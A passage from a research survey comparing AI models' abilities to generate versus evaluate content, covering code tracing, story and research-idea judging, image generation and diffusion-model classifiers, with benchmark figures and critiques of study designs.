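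Another drawback of using correct programs to test tracing is that a model can predict their outputs from their purpose alone. But each model did best on its own code, so the models did not rely only on purpose, which is the same for every correct program for a given problem. On HumanEval, DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5 per cent on its own programs and between 48.7 and 55.3 per cent on those of other models. Its scores on the other models' programs rose by four to eight points when it rewrote them before tracing, so unfamiliar style was probably part of the difficulty.

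A correct output doesn't prove that the model traced the program correctly. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a score that addresses this by penalising a model that answers a later question about a program correctly after answering an earlier one incorrectly.

### Comparing two programs

Judging an answer by comparing it with one's own is much harder for code than for trivia, because two correct programs may look nothing alike and no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing.

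In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on this comparison, using 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 78.0 and 73.5 per cent correct, while GPT-4o scored 65.0 per cent. Some pairs were different solutions that two people had submitted to the same contest problem, and these are the most similar to a candidate program paired with a model's own solution. On these, o3-mini scored 84.2 per cent and GPT-4o 71.0 per cent, so a model that judged candidates by comparing them with its own solution would still make a fair number of mistakes.

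Models did worse on code that automatic tools had restructured. In the two hardest categories, the best scores were 62.3 and 68.8 per cent. For pairs of programs written for graphics processors, o3-mini recognised 90.5 per cent of the pairs that behaved differently but only 27.5 per cent of the equivalent pairs. It apparently treated a large difference in appearance as a difference in behaviour. It could also make the opposite mistake. It correctly called one such pair equivalent, but still called it equivalent after the researchers deleted a line that the second program needed.

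The standard prompt asked for only a yes or a no, so models that don't reason before answering couldn't write out their working. Letting GPT-4o do so lowered its score slightly, to 62.5 per cent. The reasoning models' advantage therefore seems to come from their training and not just from having room to write.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that model judges also changed their verdicts on a program after edits that don't affect what it does, such as renaming variables or adding a claim that the code is correct. Models err in both directions. The weaker models of 2024 approved too many incorrect programs that looked plausible, whereas *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports a systematic tendency to reject code that meets its requirements. A general tendency to approve plausible code can't explain both results.

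### Running the program instead

Newer models still make tracing errors when they can't run the code. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, built artificial programs so that they could vary one difficulty at a time. In one task, the model had to edit only the parts of a program that would run. To find those parts, it had to work through a loop of 5 to 200 steps. All eight models tested without tools, including GPT-5.5, became less accurate as the tasks grew.

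Agents, which are models that can run commands and programs, stayed close to perfect on this task because they could execute the code and read the result. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, did better with tools on the largest tracing tasks than GPT-5.5 did without them. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) reports a similar benefit for reviewing code. Models that checked programs by imagining how they would run made up steps and confidently approved faulty code. Actually running the programs caught errors that better planning could not. The tracing gap therefore matters much less for a programmer who can run the code.

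Agents that can run code still have some difficulties. Balepur and colleagues also gave agents two blocks of code that were mostly equivalent but written differently, and asked them to move all the shared logic into one place, leaving only the real differences. Accuracy fell as the blocks grew from 5 to 200 lines. The agents preserved the program's behaviour in over 90 per cent of cases, and most failures came from leaving too many lines unmerged. Giving matching variables the same names helped most. The failure to merge lines resembles o3-mini's tendency to treat equivalent programs as different, although an agent may also leave a line alone if it is unsure whether moving it would break something.

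The evidence from real software is weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from software projects, agents failed slightly more often when they made more calls to read and analyse code. The number of these calls had a correlation of −0.200 with success, compared with −0.159 for the number of lines edited. These correlations account for only about 4 and 2.5 per cent of the variation in success, so neither number predicts failure well. The number of calls may also be a poor measure of how much understanding a task requires, because agents may read more when a task is hard for other reasons.

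## Judging stories, jokes and research ideas

Stories, jokes and research ideas have no answer key, so researchers score a model's judgments by how often they match those of experts or readers. People disagree about them too, which limits how high any judge can score.

### The ceiling set by agreement between people

Suppose two experts picking the better of two stories agree 60 per cent of the time, and a model agrees with one of them 55 per cent of the time. The model's score is low, but another expert would score only about five points higher. That gap is still large relative to chance, because random guessing would score 50, which puts the model only half as far above chance as the expert.

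When two experts agree about 60 per cent of the time, the highest score a judge can reach is between 60 and 72 per cent, depending on how the disagreements are spread across the pairs. If experts split 72 to 28 on every pair, two of them agree about 60 per cent of the time (0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60), and a judge that always chose the more popular story would agree with 72 per cent of them. If experts are unanimous on a fifth of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 60 per cent of the time, but no judge can score above 60.

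In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts and a model judge compared ten pairs of AI-generated research reports. The model agreed with an individual expert more often (68 per cent of the time) than two experts agreed with each other (58 per cent). Given how often the experts disagreed, any judge could be expected to match an individual expert at most 70 per cent of the time, so the model may have been nearly as good as the test allows. With only ten pairs, however, the margin of error on the model's figure runs from 54 to 80 per cent.

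### Fiction

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) tested the same models as writers and as judges. The researchers summarised the plots of twelve *New Yorker* stories in a sentence each, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from every summary. Ten experts, including writing teachers and literary agents, assessed the originals and the generated stories, 48 in all, without knowing who had written them. Three experts read each story and answered fourteen yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the ending feels earned or abrupt.

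The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7 per cent of these tests, compared with 30.0 per cent for Claude's stories, 27.9 per cent for GPT-4's and 8.7 per cent for GPT-3.5's. The three models then answered the same questions about all the stories. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.41 among the experts. Each model's average kappa with the majority of the experts was between −0.01 and 0.04.

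By a rough calculation, a judge that passed every *New Yorker* story on every question and failed all the others would get a kappa of at least 0.5, so the models' verdicts can't have followed even that simple division. A judge that approves nearly everything also gets a kappa near zero, so the averages don't show whether the models approved too much or judged erratically.

Since the models wrote far worse than the professionals, their poor judging isn't evidence that they generate better than they evaluate, relative to humans. Amateurs might have been a closer match. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding amateur stories but decided that amateur writers were too hard to define and recruit.

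In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two stories had more upvotes. They used 2,480 pairs of stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum in response to writing prompts. To make the votes a fairer measure, they required the more popular story to be the newer one and balanced the pairs for length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 73 per cent of pairs, and GPT-4.1 on 70 per cent. Small models that the researchers trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78 per cent. This shows that a model can do better than Claude did, but the highest possible score is unknown because upvotes don't measure how often two readers would agree.

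Claude did worse on stories by models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the trained models scored them. Crowd workers then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt. They preferred the higher-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the other 41 per cent, while Claude's choices matched theirs at chance level. The comparison favours the trained model, since these were the pairs on which its scores differed most. Still, Claude's result resembles what Jiang and colleagues found with trivia and mathematics, where models gained almost nothing by choosing among their own answers.

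Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, also tested judges on model-written texts, from poems to advertisements. Trained annotators rated the texts for creativity, and the researchers kept 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in which at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. On average, fourteen models chose the text the annotators preferred 53.9 per cent of the time. The best, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, reached 68.7 per cent in English, and reasoning models did no better than the others. Differences in human taste are unlikely to explain such low scores, because the researchers had removed the pairs annotators disagreed on most.

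The paper also reports 81.8 per cent for reward models (models trained to score text) that write out their reasoning first, but this is one model's English score. The other two got 56.8 and 62.5 per cent. The high score suggests that a small model can learn what these annotators liked. It may have learned partly from length, because the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

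### Blindness, taste and favouritism

A model that disagrees with people about which text is better may be unable to tell good from bad, may have different but stable preferences, or may favour text like its own. Each explanation predicts different mistakes. A model that can't tell good from bad scores near chance and often changes its verdict when the two texts swap places. A model with different but stable preferences gives the same verdict each time and can score well below chance. A bias towards its own style should matter most when only one of the texts resembles the model's writing.

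In *Beyond Correctness*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 seems to have had different preferences from the annotators rather than been unable to tell good writing from bad. It agreed with them on only 42.0 per cent of the 600 Chinese pairs, and on promotional writing only 28.0 per cent of the time. Guessing would almost never score as low as 42 per cent on that many pairs, so o3 must have preferred something the annotators disliked. The judges' average of 53.9 per cent, which the paper describes as indistinguishable from chance, combines judges that were clearly better than chance with others that were clearly worse.

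Models may also share preferences about research questions. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), people and models compared questions by how non-obvious they were. Two experts agreed 60 per cent of the time and two models 52 per cent, but agreement between an expert and a model fell as low as 22 per cent. The experts noted that many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were less original, and the paper suggests that model judges may reward this language. These preferences may not be stable, however, since *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that current novelty judges are brittle.

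The same comparison of research questions provides some evidence of favouritism, because the model judges tended to break ties in favour of generated questions. They may have detected something familiar in the text, or just preferred the kind of phrasing that models tend to write. Either way, preferring model text is an error only if people don't prefer it too. Favouritism also can't explain the mistakes on *LitBench*'s main test, where people wrote both stories. To isolate favouritism, a study would need to pair a judge's own text with text by others that people rate equally highly, and see which the judge prefers.

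### Cartoon captions and headlines

*The New Yorker* runs a contest in which readers submit and rate captions for a cartoon. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) turned the contest into a test for models. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo later picked the funnier of two captions about 70 per cent of the time.

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) compared a model trained on this task with five experts, who agreed strongly with each other. The model scored slightly below the best expert, Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and the contest's creator. The 100 pairs were fairly easy to judge, though, because each set a first-place caption against one ranked 1,000th, or a 30th-place caption against one ranked 300th.

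Choosing between two good jokes is harder. *HumorRank* (2026) used 90 pairs of jokes about headlines, all meant to be funny, and found no significant difference between how often a Llama judge agreed with people and how often people agreed with each other. This is weak evidence of equal skill, since a test with 90 pairs and three human raters could easily miss a difference of ten points. These results also cover only judging, so they can't show whether models are better at judging or at generating.

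### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a model's ideas with those of 49 natural language processing researchers. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source.

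The reviewers gave the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, did not differ significantly. The researchers' ideas were probably not their best, since 37 of the 49 researchers had come up with theirs on the spot.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. Each received a randomly assigned idea from their chosen topics, and the work took 103 hours on average. New reviewers scored the resulting papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

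| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, carried out | Model ideas, proposal | Model ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost significantly more points than the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead, but their lead is not significant when each idea counts once. Reviewers may have happened to overrate the model's 24 ideas at the start, since these began at 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while the model's ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. That would explain perhaps half a point of their almost two-point drop.

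The main reason seems to be that the first reviewers had to guess from proposals whether a method would work, while the later reviewers could see the results. Correlations between scores before and after the experiments were mostly weak, for human ideas as well as the model's. The model's ideas had looked better than they were, and even a judge that agreed perfectly with the first reviewers would have predicted poorly which ideas would succeed.

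More recent model proposals also score below human work. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers rated proposals from model-based agents about 11 points lower on a 100-point scale than human papers from 2026. The gap in expected success was 15 points in one comparison and 26 in another. Nobody told the reviewers which were which, but they judged the model proposals to be AI-written far more often than the human papers, and this suspicion may have lowered the scores.

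### Models as reviewers of ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto also tested models as reviewers. To measure agreement between people, they used half of the reviewers to find the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and found that the other half agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The best model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, matched the reviewers' average scores 53.3 per cent of the time. The published percentages all fit a set of 60 ideas. If so, Claude would have got 32 right, compared with about 30 by guessing.

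This is close to the design needed for a human-relative reversal, because the ideas got similar overall scores and 24 of the reviewers had also written ideas. But the gap in judging is fewer than two ideas out of 60, and the model's apparent success as a writer disappeared in the experiments. The ranking step is another hint that the model generated better ideas than it could pick out. When one of the researchers chose 49 ideas from the same pool, only 17 were among the model's choices, and the overall score rose from 4.85 to 5.34, an increase of borderline statistical significance.

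*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also reports low agreement between models and scientists. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research rated research ideas with the same rubric as scientists, and their ratings never correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, which leaves little room to separate good ideas from bad ones.

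Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, avoided relying on opinion by asking models which of two methods had performed better in published experiments. GPT-4.1, even with access to earlier papers, was right on 51.9 per cent of pairs. An answer counted only if the model picked the right method again when the order of the two was swapped, so a model that guessed afresh each time would have scored 25 per cent. The paper is therefore too harsh in calling models not trained on such pairs no better than random guessing. After training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77 per cent.

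On 45 pairs about language research, the trained system scored 64.4 per cent, and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9 per cent. The individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1 per cent of the time. That is only about six points more than the 69 per cent expected from five people tossing coins, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. On this task, agreement with experts would have been a nearly useless measure of a judge's ability, and only the experimental results could show that the trained system had learned something.

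## Making images and understanding them

West and colleagues also tested their hypothesis on images. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, drew pictures from written prompts, and other systems then had to pick out the right picture or answer questions about it.

For the selection test, the researchers took 100 prompts from each of four collections. COCO contains people's captions for photographs. PaintSkill's prompts specify objects, their number and their positions. T2ICompBench's prompts combine attributes and relations, and DrawBench's include long descriptions, rare words and deliberately difficult requests. Midjourney makes four images per prompt. Users would normally keep the best one, so the researchers counted a prompt as a success if crowd workers accepted the best of the four.

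CLIP and OpenCLIP, which can't generate images but can score how well an image matches a text, were given a prompt and two images and had to choose the image that matched. In easy pairs, the wrong image was a good picture for a different prompt. In hard pairs, it came from the same prompt but contained a subtle mistake. OpenCLIP chose correctly on nearly every easy pair but on only about 69 per cent of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

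The table shows percentages, with the best result among eight versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP for each collection.

| Prompts | Midjourney, best of four | Best judge, hard pairs | People, hard pairs | Best judge, easy and hard averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85 | 75 | 86 | 88 |
| PaintSkill | 80 | 71 | 99 | 85 |
| T2ICompBench | 71 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| DrawBench | 63 | 69 | 100 | 85 |

West and colleagues calculate overall accuracy as the plain average of the easy and hard pairs, and they state in a figure caption that the models' generative accuracy lags behind their discriminative accuracy. But on the hard pairs alone, Midjourney scores higher than the judges on COCO and PaintSkill and lower on the other two collections. Correcting for guessing as well lowers the judges' scores to between 38 and 52, below Midjourney's on all four.

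Midjourney's score depends just as much on the scoring method. If its four attempts at a prompt succeed or fail independently, an 85 per cent chance that at least one succeeds corresponds to a 38 per cent chance for each image. These figures therefore can't show whether generation is ahead of judgment, even if we ignore that separate systems did the two jobs.

The comparison between the judges and people is sounder. The 11-point difference on COCO could be chance, since there were only about 50 hard pairs, but the other differences are too large to be chance. People had some advantage, because the researchers kept a wrong image only if three workers agreed about it, which removed the pairs that people find unclear. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) also lists word order, spatial relations and counting as known weaknesses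 of models like CLIP, so some of the fall to 69 per cent may be specific to these models.

### Polished pictures and correct ones

To show a reversal relative to humans, the study would also need a human score for making images, and it has none. West and colleagues considered it impractical to ask people to make detailed images. They assumed that an average person couldn't match Midjourney's style, and concluded that people would score lower on generation.

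However, the generation score reflects only whether workers thought an image matched its prompt, not its style. If a prompt asked for two dogs to the left of a car, most raters would presumably accept a crude pencil sketch. Midjourney failed on more than a third of the DrawBench prompts even with four attempts at each. If people drew the prompts more faithfully than that, they would be ahead at both making and choosing images, and there would be no reversal.

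The assumption is safe if generation means producing a polished picture. But then the test of understanding should also measure polish, for instance by asking which of two pictures is better painted, whereas CLIP only had to judge how well pictures matched the prompt. The argument therefore compares a model's advantage in one quality with its disadvantage in another. Researchers could get the missing human score for generation by asking people to sketch the prompts and telling raters to ignore drawing skill.

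The interrogative test used 100 other prompts and 1,871 questions about the resulting images, such as whether an object is present or where it is. People answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly, depending on the collection. The largest version of BLIP-2, an open model that answers questions about images, scored between 85 and 91 per cent. Microsoft's BingChat scored between 80 and 87 per cent, and Google's Bard between 56 and 74. Both chatbots sometimes refused to discuss images containing people, and their scores exclude those questions.

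All of these systems did worse than people, but the simpler BLIP-2 did better than the two chatbots, which surprised the researchers. The size of the gap therefore depended largely on which 2023 product answered the questions. In this part of the study, Midjourney satisfied only 52 per cent of the PaintSkill prompts, while BLIP-2 answered 89 per cent of the questions about the pictures. The two figures aren't comparable, because a question concerns one detail and a prompt requires the whole picture to be right, but they hardly suggest that Midjourney was better at making pictures than BLIP-2 was at understanding them.

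### Using an image generator as a judge

Testing one system on both making and understanding images requires a way to get judgments from an image generator. Many generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise with the help of the caption. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

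Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use the same network to choose a caption for an existing picture:

1. Add noise to the picture.
2. Have the network predict the noise once for each candidate caption.
3. Measure how far each prediction is from the noise that was really added.
4. Repeat this with other amounts and patterns of noise, and average the errors.
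5. Choose the caption with the lowest average error.

For a picture *x* and a caption *c*, the error is

error(c) = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖², where x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is the added noise, x_t is the noisy picture, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. The number ᾱ_t sets how much of the original picture remains at noise level *t*, and E is the average over noise levels and patterns. A low error roughly means that the model assigns the picture a high probability given the caption. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the best choice is the caption that gives the picture the highest probability. This method chooses a caption using the model's probabilities, without asking the model a question in words.

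The errors vary far more with the random noise than with the caption, so Li and colleagues test every caption with the same noise. The method is still slow, taking about 1,000 seconds per picture to choose among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

With this method, Stable Diffusion 2.0 named the right ImageNet category for 61.4 per cent of pictures, compared with 58.2 per cent for a small version of CLIP and 76.8 per cent for a large OpenCLIP model. Stable Diffusion did better than both on Winoground, which tests whether a judge can match two captions to their pictures when the captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". It solved 38.5 per cent of these items, compared with 33.0 per cent for the large OpenCLIP model, 25 per cent for guessing and 89.5 per cent for people. A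 generator can therefore be a better judge than the kind of model that judged Midjourney's images and still be far worse than people.

Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested whether models connect a colour with the right object. The models chose between two captions for a computer-made scene with two objects. When both captions described the whole scene, such as a yellow sphere and a grey cube or a grey sphere and a yellow cube, Google's Imagen was right 100 per cent of the time, Stable Diffusion 85 per cent and CLIP 54 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. When the captions named only one object, such as a yellow sphere or a grey sphere, Imagen fell to 73 per cent and Stable Diffusion to 59 per cent.

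Imagen often chose the colour of the larger object. Clark and Jaini suggest that mentioning the colour of a large area helps the network remove noise, even if the caption gives that colour to the wrong shape. If so, the caption with the lowest error isn't always the one the model would treat as correct when drawing, so the method can underestimate what the model has learned.

They also found a link between what a model draws well and what it recognises. Imagen draws legible text better than Stable Diffusion does, and it also read digits in photographs of house numbers far more accurately, scoring 62.7 per cent against 13.4 (CLIP scored 21.5). But the comparison exaggerates the difference in reading, because those photographs are tiny and Stable Diffusion handles tiny images badly. Shrinking ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels cut its accuracy from 61.9 to 15.5 per cent.

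Generators also resemble people in relying more on shape than on texture to recognise objects. If a picture shows the outline of a cat filled in with the texture of elephant skin, people see a cat, while many image classifiers label it an elephant. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that people go by shape 96 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for Imagen, 93 for Stable Diffusion and 92 for Parti, another image generator. A model that goes by shape can still name the shape wrongly. In Clark and Jaini's test, Imagen named it correctly for 84 per cent of such pictures, Stable Diffusion for 73 and CLIP for 52. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that the preference for shape rose steadily, to nearly 70 per cent, as the generative share of a model's training increased. Learning to make images thus seems to bring at least this part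 of a model's perception closer to that of people.

### Stable Diffusion judging its own pictures

Jeong and colleagues had three versions of Stable Diffusion both make and judge images. Each version made four images for every prompt. Three people checked each image, and it counted as correct only if all three approved it. The model then had to choose the caption of each correct image from several candidates. For example, it had to pick "a parking meter left of a teddy bear" over the same caption with "right of", "above" or "below".

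The table gives percentages for the newest of the three, Stable Diffusion 3 medium.

| What the prompt specifies | Pictures drawn correctly | Right caption, own correct pictures | Right caption, correct pictures by Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 98 | 100 | 94 |
| A colour | 84 | 100 | 94 |
| Two objects | 77 | 98 | 78 |
| A number of objects | 72 | 96 | 68 |
| A colour for each of two objects | 63 | 98 | 60 |
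| Relative position | 28 | 94 | 45 |

The model was better at judging its own pictures than at drawing them in every category. For position, it drew fewer than three in ten pictures correctly, but it chose the right caption from four options for 94 per cent of those correct pictures. Jeong and colleagues conclude that diffusion models understand what they can generate.

However, that test is easier than it looks. When a model draws a picture from a caption, it will usually consider the picture probable given that caption, even if the picture is wrong. A model that always chose the original caption would score 100 per cent on the correct pictures and never detect a wrong one. Jeong and colleagues partly address this by also testing the models on all the pictures they drew, including the wrong ones. The models chose the original caption less often in this test, so they weren't simply recovering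 it. But this doesn't show how many of its own wrong pictures a model would reject, which we would need to know to compare how well it judges pictures with how well it draws them.

Pictures by another model don't have this problem, and on those by Stable Diffusion 2.0 most of the lead disappears. The newer model chose the right caption about as often as it drew two objects correctly, and slightly less often than it drew the right number of objects or gave two objects the right colours. Correcting for lucky guesses would lower its judging scores further. (The figure for position depends on only 19 pictures.)

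Some of the drop comes from how the researchers extracted the verdicts. The standard method counts all noise levels equally, but in some tests on unfamiliar pictures, Stable Diffusion 3 medium got no correct answers at more than half of the levels. When Jeong and colleagues used 5 per cent of a dataset to learn better weights for the noise levels, the model's accuracy at connecting attributes with objects in one set of computer-made scenes rose from 63 to 98 per cent. On a test of spatial relations, it rose only from 30 to 42 per cent. Changing these few weights can hardly have taught the model which colour belongs to which object, so it must already have known most of this. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) uses Li and colleagues' method on simple synthetic images to exclude accidental clues, but any low scores could likewise be due to unfamiliar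 pictures.

Models that generated better images did not evaluate images better on existing benchmarks. Across ten collections of images that the models hadn't made, Stable Diffusion 3 medium averaged 39 per cent with the standard method, while earlier versions, which generate far worse images, reached 43 per cent. CLIP models usually did better than all three versions, except on questions about position. With the learned weights, Stable Diffusion 3 medium became the best of the three on the tasks where the researchers tried them, so its low score was at least partly due to how the standard method extracted answers from the model.

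### Models that answer in words or in pictures

Unified multimodal models accept text and images and can respond with either, so researchers can give them the same question in two forms. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 646 such questions. In one, the model is shown three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers, either by saying "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. GPT-5-mini graded the answers against reference answers, and in a check of 200 verdicts, 92 per cent matched human judgements.

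The averages below, in per cent, cover the eleven unified systems in the paper's results.

| Kind of question | Right in words | Right as a picture | Systems that did better in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 85 | 55 | 11 of 11 |
| Counting and swapping numbers | 13 | 6 | 10 of 11 |
| Editing instructions | 64 | 54 | 8 of 11 |
| Reasoning | 32 | 11 | 11 of 11 |

Answers in words, which Wang and colleagues call understanding, did better in 40 of the 44 comparisons. The entry for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 may combine two models, since the text in the paper's examples comes from GPT-5-mini, but the overall result doesn't depend on that entry.

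This result is evidence against the idea that models can draw more than they understand, but it isn't a test of evaluation, because the systems didn't have to judge a picture and they generated their answers in words too. Drawing an answer requires everything that saying it does, plus the ability to draw. Most people would show the same gap. For example, many know that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* but couldn't draw a likeness of him.

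The exceptions are models that edited images better than they described the results. Bagel, an open model, carried out 76 per cent of the editing instructions correctly but described the result correctly only 59 per cent of the time. OmniGen2 carried out 56 per cent and described only 10 per cent, but it may have misread the request for a description, since it answered 86 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly in words. Bagel's result is harder to explain away and comes closest to showing that one model can generate better than it understands, although a written description could fail by omitting a detail that a picture supplies automatically. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image also did better at editing, but only by four points, or about four questions.

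A model can score about the same in words and in pictures while getting different questions right. OneCAT, another open model, answered 9 per cent of the number questions correctly in words and nearly 10 per cent in pictures, but fewer than 3 per cent in both. Wang and colleagues compute a gap score that accounts for these mismatches and for each task's difficulty. The score measures how poorly the two abilities match, but not which is stronger.

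They also tested whether training a model to read or draw something improves the other skill. They took about 100 facts and object names, some deliberately changed (a microwave oven became a rice cooker, for example), and trained three models on either reading or drawing them. When the models learned new names for objects by reading pictures, their reading scores rose sharply but their drawings hardly changed. Training on drawing had the opposite effect. Facts the models had not known before carried over between reading and drawing a little better. In Show-o, one of the three models, reading improved within a few thousand training steps, but drawing took much longer to reach nearly the same level.

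The final scores depend on about 20 test items, a fifth of the examples, which is too few to detect a small benefit. The experiment also covers only brief additional training on isolated facts. A model that learned both tasks from the start, over billions of pictures, could connect them more closely.

Comparisons between finished models haven't shown a general benefit either. Qwen3-VL 8B, which reads images but doesn't draw, beat the similarly sized Bagel on all four kinds of question when both answered in words, although the two models also differ in training data. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) is designed to avoid that problem by comparing unified models with the image-reading models they were built on. It covers 3,000 tasks and more than 30 models, and reports that generating images helps understanding in specific situations.

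## Studies that find judging easier than producing

Two 2026 studies of text compare producing and judging on the same items, and both report that judging is usually easier. Their results depend on the test format as much as those of studies that report the opposite.

### Speaking and judging in context

Pragmatics is the study of how context fixes what is appropriate to say. If someone asks how old the current king of France is, for example, a good reply points out that France has no king. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested models as "speakers", which produce a response, and as "listeners", which judge one. They used three tasks, the first two in German:

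- False presuppositions: the speaker responds to a political prompt that takes something false for granted, and succeeds by rejecting the assumption. The listener labels a response as accepting the assumption, not accepting it, or unclear, and succeeds by matching human annotators.
- Antipresuppositions: the speaker completes a sentence with one of two given words, such as "the" or "a". The listener decides whether a completed sentence is appropriate ("a sun" is odd when there is only one).
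- Deduction: the speaker supplies a colour that makes a conclusion follow from some statements. The listener decides whether a stated conclusion follows.

Fourteen models did the last two tasks, and three of them also did the first, which used two datasets. Models scored higher at judging than at producing in 21 of these 34 comparisons, lower in 11 and the same in two. The table gives percentages for some of the models on the last two tasks.

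| Model | Choosing the word | Judging the sentence | Supplying the colour | Judging the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 82 | 32 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 99 | 69 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 92 | 50 | 47 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 96 | 48 | 56 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42 | 98 | 0 | 54 |
| Llama 8B | 45 | 32 | 3 | 51 |

On deduction, models scored higher at judging than at producing mostly because verdicts are easier to guess. Llama 8B judged 51 per cent of conclusions correctly and supplied a valid colour 3 per cent of the time, but random guessing would get half of the verdicts right and would seldom produce a valid colour. Only GPT-5 got more than 56 per cent of the verdicts right. The researchers' program counted answers it couldn't read as wrong, which explains the lowest scores. It could read only 5 per cent of Claude's verdicts, and nearly all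 of those were right.

The false-presupposition task gave the listener much more help than the speaker. The listener's prompt stated the false assumption and included the human annotators' guidelines, whereas the speaker saw only the misleading prompt. The listener therefore never had to notice the problem, which may be the hardest part. Even so, Mistral 7B labelled only 33 per cent of responses correctly on one dataset, the rate expected from guessing among three labels, though as a speaker it had rejected the assumption only 2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 78 per cent at judging and 84 at speaking on that dataset, and 63 and 38 on the other. Correcting for guessing lowers its judging scores to about 67 and 45, which puts judging well behind speaking on the first dataset and slightly ahead on the second.

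In the antipresupposition task, "speaking" meant choosing between two given words. West and colleagues would call that a selective test, so this task compares two tests of understanding. Ten of the 14 models still did better at judging whole sentences, apparently because most models favoured "a" when choosing a word, even where the context required "the". Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that the models may partly be copying the "a" in the preceding sentence. Where "the" was right, many models chose it no more often than chance but judged nearly all the finished sentences correctly. The advantage of judging over choosing largely disappeared where "a" was right.

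GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time, so their judging scores could at best have equaled their choosing scores. (In the study by Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, stronger models tended to gain more from picking among answers.) The two models' judging scores may also be lower because choosing requires knowing only which word is better, while judging requires deciding whether the worse word is bad enough to call the sentence inappropriate.

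### Does a correct judgment predict a correct production?

Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether models succeed in both roles on the same items. Their measure is

Δ = P(speaks correctly | judges correctly) − P(speaks correctly | judges wrongly)

In the deduction task, GPT-4.1 supplied a valid colour on 97 per cent of the items it judged correctly and on 50 per cent of those it misjudged, a difference (Δ) of about 48 points. A Δ near zero would mean that the model was about as likely to produce a correct response on items it misjudged as on items it judged correctly.

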